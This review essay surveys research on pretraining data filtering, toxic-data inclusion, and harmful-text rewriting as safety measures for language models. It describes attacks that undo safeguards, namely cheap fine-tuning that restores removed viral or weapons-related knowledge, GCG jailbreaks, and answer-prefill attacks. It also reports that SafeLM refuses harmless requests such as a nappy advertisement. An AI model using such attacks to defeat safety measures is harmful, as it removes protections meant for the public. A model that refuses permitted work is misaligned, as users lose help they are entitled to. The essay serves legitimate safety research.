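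Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. People unfamiliar with African American English often mark it as toxic, and much genuinely toxic text is about minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of these groups with toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same labels would probably make the same mistakes, leaving the model with less text from which to learn how these groups write. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

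### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the target is specific technical knowledge. The main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tested whether removing text related to biological weapons produces a model that lacks this knowledge and is hard to teach it later. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

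Their filter has two stages. First, a blocklist flags documents with at least two listed technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. A classifier can then review the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. Because the classifier processes so few documents, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skips the review and removes all flagged documents. As in Tice and colleagues' experiment, repeated text replaced the removed tokens.

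O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no apparent decline.

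The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

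Models trained on filtered data still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web, though a person who can find the passage gains less from having a model read it. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complements filtering. No combination of methods resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

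Anthropic's results are similar but weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the remainder. Accuracy on questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in other subjects. Random guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost accuracy.

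Anthropic's study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The team compared six ways of classifying documents, using harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. The best was a large model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small trained classifier for the first pass and tried adding the large model as a second check. With the second check, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge, and scores on questions testing that knowledge rose slightly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the test examples.

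### Why eighty dollars can undo a filter

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a much less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that predict hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

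The filter itself worked, in that models trained without viral proteins did worse on tasks involving them and about as well on other proteins. The gap grew with model size. On one task, making the unfiltered model larger improved its results on both kinds of protein. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kinds of sequence they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning on permitted data alone recovered part of the loss. Scale, an AI data company that worked with university researchers, similarly reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biological model and that common techniques can recover it.

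This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two filters cost similar amounts to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in the earlier study would cost about $50 at current prices.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Tokens needed to restore performance | Up to 305 million | Up to 1.4 billion |
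| Share of original training | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Computing cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Relevant data | Expensive to collect | Mostly public |

The studies use different standards for durability. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail sooner than filtering does. Maiwald and colleagues asked how much an attacker would have to pay to defeat the safeguard. A safeguard can be ten times more durable than the alternatives and still cost less than $100 to defeat.

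The more important difference is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, and they expect collecting suitable text to be the main obstacle. The dataset they used to restore the knowledge belongs to a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. It contains only a harmless substitute for dangerous material, and real instructions would probably be harder to assemble. By contrast, most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, so removing them from a training corpus does not keep them from an attacker.

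Filtering is more useful when access to the most dangerous data is also restricted. Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained without some groups of viruses lost little ability on the others. The models therefore seem to depend on data about each group, so an attacker who can't get the restricted data might be unable to restore that part of a model's knowledge.

It is less clear whether performance is harder to restore in larger models. In the protein study, restoring it in larger models took more compute and a larger share of the original number of training tokens. Rathi and Radford found that their larger language models needed a smaller share. Some of the difference may arise because they trained larger models on more text, whereas the protein models all trained on the same amount, so the shares are not directly comparable.

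### Lacking knowledge and behaving well

Filtering appears to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, while toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests require no special facts. A model needs particular information to describe a laboratory procedure, but it can write an insult with words and grammar learned from any source, so removing every document that could teach it to be cruel would leave very little text.

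They offer this as a hypothesis, but other results fit it. They found that models trained only on the safe text in Maini and colleagues' corpus were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, which lowered the rate of bad choices after tuning by only 6 to 8 points.

The distinction between capability and inclination is not always sharp. A model inclined to deceive its developers may need information about how they monitor it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe how AI systems could cheat, sabotage their tasks or deceive people. They hope this would make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. The two effects would need separate tests, since filtering could reduce one without the other.

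Missing knowledge can also affect safety tuning. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions while continuing to answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore make this kind of tuning easier or harder, depending on the filtering method.

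Rathi and Radford think the task was easy after token removal because the model only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. This distinction would not help with toxicity, since most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless training text. It also gives developers only coarse control. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

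Before the refusal training, the filtered models still gave answers to health questions. One model's answer was that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, and another model repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. A test of attack success that counted any attempt to help would score these answers as safety failures, even though they contained nothing useful. The filter had removed knowledge without teaching the models to refuse, so a developer who also wants a model to behave well still has to train it to do so.

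## The view that some toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove later

Safety tuning can train a model to avoid toxic language only if the model can recognize it. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data weakens this ability, so filtering could make later tuning harder even though it makes the base model more polite.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used test of toxic output, reported that further training made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that prompts could still draw out toxic text. Later research suggested that tuning bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text and leaves them intact. From this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that if the knowledge of toxicity will stay in the model anyway, developers might do better to strengthen it during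 pretraining, so that later training has a clear target to suppress.

### Features as directions

As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the further a point lies along the "toxic" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic. Researchers find this direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between the activations for toxic and harmless text. The direction is at right angles to the boundary.

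Models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that represent these features therefore can't all be perpendicular. In a plane, for example, a third direction must overlap with at least one of two perpendicular ones. Overlap makes a model harder to control, because pushing its activations along one direction also pushes them along every direction that overlaps with it. Suppressing toxicity could therefore damage something unrelated.

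Li and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call entanglement. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, then its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j.

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A feature scores 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value is used because opposite directions also lie on one line, so moving along one means moving backward along the other.

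With N features in M dimensions, the entanglement of the most entangled feature is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

For three features in a plane, this bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, which they reach when their lines are 60 degrees apart. For 12 features in four dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43, which no arrangement quite reaches. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use the same bound in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* and point out that features in M dimensions can meet it exactly only if there are at most M(M + 1)/2 of them, which is 10 in four dimensions.

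The bound applies only to the most entangled feature, so other features can score lower. If two of the three lines in the plane coincide, the third can be perpendicular to both and score 0. One feature can therefore become less entangled while others become more entangled. Li and colleagues hypothesize that features with plenty of training data end up less entangled, and that filtering the corpus leaves toxicity more entangled.

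### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues first tested this on tiny models and artificial data. They generated the data with three Markov chains, which choose each symbol according to the one before it. The chains cycled through the same four symbols under different rules. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, which made 12 features for a model with only four dimensions. They varied how much data one chain contributed relative to the other two, and trained ten models on each mixture.

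When that chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8. Even the common features' entanglement was far above the theoretical minimum of 0.43.

The toy model is much more crowded than a real one. When features far outnumber dimensions, the minimum is close to √(1/M), where M is the number of dimensions. This is 0.5 for four dimensions but only 0.03 for 1,024, the width of the language model that Li and colleagues later trained. A rare feature has more room in the language model, so the toy experiment may overstate the harm of rarity.

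### From frequent concepts to steerable ones

Evidence from larger models supports the link between frequency and clean representation, at least for facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as that between a country and its capital, in three models with one to seven billion parameters. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could approximate the steps the model takes to get from the first term to the second. They used the formula to edit the model's activations, for instance to make it complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and recorded how often such edits worked.

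The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The point in pretraining at which the model passed this threshold made no difference.

These thresholds are absolute counts rather than shares of the corpus. If toxicity works the same way, a corpus of several trillion tokens may contain enough toxic examples even after ordinary filtering, and adding more would bring little benefit. However, toxicity is a much vaguer concept than a capital city, and Merullo and colleagues left vaguer concepts to future work.

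The other half of the argument is that a cleanly represented concept is easier to control. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines 24 families of concepts in five models. Shifting activations along a concept's direction changed the output more when a linear method could more easily read the concept from the activations (correlations of 0.86 to 0.91).

A similar pattern appears over the course of pretraining. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to push copies of one model, saved at successive points in pretraining, towards anger. The push had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, although the model could write angry text when prompted before then. Fear also became controllable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust did so later, and control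 over them stayed weak. These results show that clean representation and control arrive together. Because the corpus was the same throughout, they don't show that changing the mixture would make either arrive earlier.

Entanglement may be the wrong measure of cleanness, though. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. In one network, a linear method could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear method, so frequent features were again easier to recover. But overlap between related words often helped. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, and the presence of one made the other easier to reconstruct. Toxicity occurs alongside anger and insult in ordinary writing, so a model may lose nothing by storing them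 close together.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models using Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. The training data combined a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, with enough text from the forum 4chan to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

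The 4chan text comes from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected for *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). It contains 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019 on a single board called "Politically Incorrect". Nearly all the posts are anonymous and barely moderated.

The added text had little effect on general ability. With the total number of training tokens held equal, scores on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The models also became steadily better at labelling toxic statements. Probes trained on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the one with none. But the number of highly accurate heads grew more noticeably, and steering uses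 those heads.

Steering, or inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. Li and colleagues steered the 30 most suitable heads at three strengths. They also tested a prompt asking for respectful text, and SFT and DPO on public datasets.

They then gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which are about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, which are unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text. Perspective, an automatic tool from Google, scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model becomes less fluent.

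| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
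| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic on both tests. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5, with almost no loss of fluency. Two methods that label the pretraining text with toxicity scores did worse than weak steering, at 22.0 and 19.0.

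DPO is more relevant to safety tuning than steering is, because developers routinely use it in post-training. It barely changed the clean model's ToxiGen score but lowered the score of the model with 4chan data by 22 points. After SFT, the two models' scores differed by less than two points. The SFT data was mostly general instructions and code, so it taught the models little about toxicity. Any advantage from the toxic text seems to depend heavily on the kind of tuning that follows.

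Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. After DPO, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10%, although larger shares still gave better results than clean data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment. The entanglement account does not explain why toxicity rose again at higher shares, since in the toy experiment more data only made a feature cleaner.

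### The price in fluency

Strong steering did more than twice as much damage to the model trained with 4chan data as to the clean model, raising its loss by 0.61 against 0.28. A rise of 0.61 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by almost half on average. Weak steering did the same small damage to both models. If toxicity were less entangled with other abilities in the model trained with 4chan data, steering should have damaged that model less.

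The same steering setting may push harder on one model than the other, so it is fairer to compare them at equal fluency. Medium steering of the model trained with 4chan data and strong steering of the clean model give nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The probes of individual attention heads used ToxiGen texts, so steering directions taken from them might work best on ToxiGen prompts.

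The DPO result does not have this weakness. The two models were almost equally fluent afterwards, and the one with 4chan data was far less toxic on both tests.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant so that no model would be harmed by having less of it. As a result, the models with toxic data also trained for longer. The totals ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and the model with 10% toxic data had about a tenth more training than the clean one. The researchers matched token counts when they compared exam scores, but not when they compared toxicity after tuning.

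4chan text differs from C4 in more than toxicity. It consists of short, informal replies, many about elections and breaking news. A model might learn something useful for controlling tone from any large body of informal argument. Adding the same number of tokens from a well-moderated political forum would test this, but the experiment had no such condition.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy models, because nobody can list all the features of a real model. In Olmo-1B they measured how accurately probes detect toxicity. Probe accuracy is related to entanglement but is not the same thing, since a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with many others.

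Scale could also change the outcome. These models have a billion parameters and were trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, a few thousandths of what Olmo 3 was trained on. Rathi and Radford used probes to see whether models trained without medical text could still pick out medical words. Small models with token filtering were worse at this than unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew. This may not hold for toxicity, which has less vocabulary of its own.

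Perspective is an imperfect measure of toxicity. It may share the bias that Xu and colleagues found against mentions of minority groups, which are the subject of ToxiGen prompts. A model could also lower its score by avoiding the subject or writing something bland, which may partly explain the score of 2.6 from a model that has lost much of its fluency. Human readers could check for this, but the published scores are all automatic.

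Steering and DPO also differ in how long their benefits are likely to last. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch steering off, which would leave them with the more toxic of the two base models. DPO changes the parameters, but Li and colleagues measured only final behaviour and loss of capability, and did not test whether DPO's advantage survives benign fine-tuning.

### Toxic language and harmful compliance

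To test whether toxic pretraining data also helps models resist harmful requests, Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. They ran it on 200 requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%.

The difference under steering is 15 requests out of 200. If the two sets of outcomes are independent, that is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Strong steering also reduced fluency more in the model with 4chan data, and a less fluent model may fail to produce a usable harmful answer. The difference is therefore weak evidence that toxic text protects against attack, and the figures without steering show no protection.

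Other experiments with harmful content do not follow the 4chan pattern closely. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, examples of badly behaved AIs improved final behaviour only when they were spread throughout pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful text names the drug that causes a given injury. After they removed that text from pretraining, attackers who wrote the first word of the model's answer still got harmful information 31% of the time, because the models had inferred it from harmless descriptions of side effects. Removing every mention of an unsafe effect cut the rate almost to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

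### Training against toxic text

Later studies have mostly tested parts of Li and colleagues' argument, and one of them reaches low toxicity by the opposite route. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to stop models from forming a representation of toxicity in the first place. They estimated how much each training token contributed to toxic output, selected about 2% of the tokens, and reversed the sign of the loss on them:

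L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(toxic tokens).

Training lowers L, which makes the ordinary tokens more likely and the toxic ones less likely. The new models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, were up to ten times less toxic than ordinary models and up to three times less toxic than models treated with DPO or similar methods. Coalson and colleagues looked for a toxic direction in the new models' activations and did not find one.

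A clear internal representation of toxicity is therefore not necessary for low toxicity. Adding the usual alignment methods reduced toxicity further even without such a representation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning can suppress toxicity only if the model represents it well. These models were also small and trained on only a billion distinct tokens, and a different automatic classifier scored them, so their results do not show which approach would work better in a direct comparison.

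Both approaches, however, keep the toxic text in the corpus. Coalson and colleagues also tried deleting the documents that contributed most to toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the corpus lowered toxicity by at most a tenth, and removing half lowered it by a third while making the model much less fluent. Reversing the loss worked far better because the model learned from the toxic tokens what not to write.

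Raw 4chan posts come without critiques of their toxicity, and a model trained on them learns to write similar text until later tuning changes its behavior. The most relevant result for refusals comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). A model whose pretraining ended with harmful scenarios accompanied by critiques of unsafe answers lost fewer of its refusals during DPO than one whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text.

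## The view that harmful material should be rewritten and answered

Supporters of this approach agree that a model has to read about harm in order to recognise it. But next-token training on the raw text amounts to practice in writing abuse or instructions for fraud, which they don't want. So they keep the material and change how it appears, by labelling it, explaining it or turning it into a request that someone declines. A critique beside a harmful passage, for example, gives the model both the material and a sensible response to it.

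### Labels in front of sentences

The approach goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), who argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that filtering takes too much away from a model, while ordinary training makes it imitate everything it reads. Their alternative was to mark which sentences were which. A classifier scored each sentence in the corpus for toxicity, and the researchers placed a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. Training on the marked text teaches a model two probabilities for any sentence x,

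p(x | good) and p(x | bad),

with the same parameters serving both. The model can therefore learn grammar and facts from the toxic sentences as well as from the rest. To generate text, the user puts the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, then had each one write 4,096 samples. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with the markers. They ran the same comparison for leaks of personal data and for badly formatted Python code. Filtering was competitive with the markers at reducing unwanted output, and did better on code. But on personal data and code, it reduced capability more than any other method, by their main measure.

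They also tried starting late, with models that had already trained on half or nine-tenths of the data in the ordinary way. On personal data, models trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013. The best late treatment did worse, scoring 0.0018 when it covered half the run and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. The comparison was generous to the late treatment, since post-training usually gets much less than a tenth of the tokens.

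These results have limits beyond the size of the models. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the scores would leave out any toxicity it consistently misses. The models also remained open to attack by another language model that searched for prompts to draw out unwanted text, and the scores kept rising through ten rounds.

### Turning web pages into lessons

Maini and colleagues applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters and added rewriting. They compare their method to schooling, in which children first meet subjects such as violence and injustice in lessons where a teacher explains them.

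They began by scoring web text for harm from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated a sample of pages and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers then used 10,000 rated examples to train a small classifier. They also gave the rating instructions to a seven-billion-parameter language model, and kept the higher of the two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Automatic ratings can also be badly wrong: one model they tried gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

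Text that scored 0 stayed as it was. For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text in one of a dozen formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. Its instructions were to introduce sensitive ideas with some context, explain why they are sensitive, and keep each sentence harmless when read alone. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

One original page was a picture listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs and invited readers to sign in and comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the people in the picture, and the parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them. This adds the moral context that the original page lacked. The researchers wanted rewriting to preserve the facts, but the opening of the new version leaves out the town, the date and the souvenir trade.

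Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The researchers replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to make the conversations less uniform. They then had a model turn the conversations into moral-education articles, which explain the same points in the style of an educational website.

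### A warning tag

The last part of the method resembles Korbak and colleagues' markers. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning that the content may be unsafe, at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. A model trained this way learns to predict the token when the surrounding text is harmful.

The SafeBeam procedure uses that expectation during generation. It builds several candidate answers in parallel, one token at a time. At each step it computes the probability that each candidate's next token would be the tag, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely text among the rest. Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.40. SafeBeam discards the last two and continues with whichever of the first two is the more likely text. Because it only ranks candidates against each other and always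 discards half, it will still continue with a harmful candidate if all of them are harmful.

### What each step added

Maini and colleagues gave all their models nearly the same safety tuning, using general conversations and two public collections of safety examples, though the tagged models also saw some tagged examples. Straight after tuning, every model complied with almost none of the harmful requests, so testing only at that point would have suggested that the pretraining data made no difference.

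The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems and repeated the test. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this benign fine-tuning. From the third row on, each version builds on the one above it. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability, which Maini and colleagues report for four of the six versions.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
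|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

The models scored almost alike after safety tuning but differed greatly in how well their refusals lasted. It is slightly unclear how alike their scores were, because Maini and colleagues also write that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate. That would mean it started at about 10%, which is low but not near zero.

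Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures do not support this. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals, and its proportional reduction was also the smallest of the three. The order in which the researchers added the data may also matter, since the moral education articles cover the same topics as the refusals already in the mix.

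The final drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, comes from changes to both the data and how the model generates text. The 20.0% rate is therefore a better guide to the effect of the training text alone, and it is about half the rate for raw web text.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tags only after pretraining. A normally pretrained model that first saw the tags during instruction tuning had a rate of about 30% after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for a model pretrained with them. The second model appears to be the full version, which was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and articles. If so, the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from seeing the tags early.

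A similar doubt applies to the refusal conversations, which are much like the examples developers normally use in post-training. The ordinary model did not get an equal number of extra refusals later, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more refusals. Rewritten text tests this view more cleanly because it adds explanation without adding refusals. Used alone, it lowered the rate by 5.2 points compared with raw text.

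### Refusing harmless requests

Maini and colleagues also tested their models on 300 requests that sound harmful but are not. In their introduction, they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals and refer readers to the results. But they report no such loss in the results section, where a caption describes helpfulness as the same or better.

The abstract of the version that Maini and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, reports no decline on general tasks but does not mention refusals of harmless requests. This leaves open whether the model refuses too often, because a model can answer every question in a general knowledge test and still refuse too many ordinary users.

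Later testing did find that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, refused too many requests. Li, Tang and colleagues gave it 300 everyday requests and rated 88.7% of its answers as helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary safety-tuned model of the same size. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies, and it refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, partly on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate. It scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 27% for the ordinary model.

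The two models differed in their post-training as well as their pretraining, so the rewritten web text may not be the cause. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave all their models the same post-training, and those that began training on Maini and colleagues' data earlier in pretraining refused fewer harmless requests. SafeLM's problem may therefore come more from its post-training.

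### Harmful answers learned from safe text

Rewriting harmful text in the corpus offers less protection if a model can work out the harmful content from text that nobody would think to rewrite. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with their artificial world of drugs and effects, where removing the harmful text had failed to stop attackers from getting harmful answers.

The world contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes. Its safe text describes the drugs' side effects, and it also starts from healthy outcomes and names drugs that produce them. A model can learn from this text to reason backwards from an effect to a drug. It can then do the same for injuries, which produces the answers that count as harmful.

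Rewriting harmful text worked less well than removing it in this study. The researchers rewrote each harmful statement to describe the outcome as dangerous. When attackers wrote the first word of the answer, models trained on the rewritten text gave harmful information 43% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the harmful text. After benign fine-tuning, the rates were 62% and 43%. This is probably because a model still learns the link between a drug and an injury from a warning that names the drug.

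This result does not directly contradict Maini and colleagues. In the artificial world, the harm is a single fact, so a rewrite that keeps the fact is still harmful. Much of the harmful text on the web is dangerous or offensive because of its attitude, which a rewrite can change. Li, Tang and colleagues also used a fixed set of templates and very small models (135 million parameters), and did not add moral-education articles. Their experiment does suggest that rewriting is a poor choice for dangerous technical knowledge, where removal has worked best.

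### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues' own method adds safety reflections to the pretraining text. They divided web pages into passages of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each passage, and inserted the label directly after it. The label is either "Safe", or "Unsafe" followed by the type of harm. An end-of-text marker follows each "Unsafe" label, so the model also learns to stop there. The example answers in SFT contain labels in the same form.

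Maini and colleagues place their tags at random positions, so a tag can appear before the words that make a passage harmful. A verdict always refers to the text just before it, so a model trained on verdicts learns to check what it has already written and can do so without a special procedure such as SafeBeam.

In the artificial world, the researchers removed the harmful text and added verdicts to the rest. This reduced the share of harmful answers to 7.6% when attackers wrote the first word and to 2.2% after benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on safe questions was 75%, slightly higher than with removal alone.

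They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. To see which stage mattered, they added verdicts to pretraining, to SFT, to both or to neither. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful answers. In the first column, the attacker supplies the opening characters of a harmful answer. The other two show the automated GCG attack on two sets of requests.

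| Where the verdicts appear | Supplied opening | GCG, first set | GCG, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection, and on one set of requests the model did much worse. Most of the improvement came from SFT. Combining SFT with verdicts in pretraining stopped about 40% to 80% of the attacks that still succeeded with SFT alone, depending on the type of attack. Minder and colleagues similarly found that their first-person comments needed matching post-training to have their full effect.

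Part of the gain came from better recognition of harm. In a classification test, the model with verdicts at both stages caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with verdicts only in SFT. The advantage appeared in models from 135 million to four billion parameters, although models with verdicts only in SFT improved quickly with size. More frequent verdicts also seem to help. In smaller models, attacks that supplied an opening succeeded 21% of the time when verdicts came every 100 words, and 27% to 39% when they were further apart.

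The protection against fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that customers send training data to a company, which runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The company can mix about 30 of its own tuning examples into the customer's data and start every answer with the token that opens a verdict. With both precautions, harmful compliance was 0% after mathematics training, compared with about 21% without them, and 7% after training on harmful examples, compared with about 80%. The method is therefore of little use for an open-weight model that someone deliberately retrains.

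SafeLM did no better after training on harmful examples. It complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% when the researchers used SafeBeam, even though the training mixed in the few original tuning examples. The resistance that Maini and colleagues found after mathematics training evidently does not extend to an attacker who trains the model on harmful answers.

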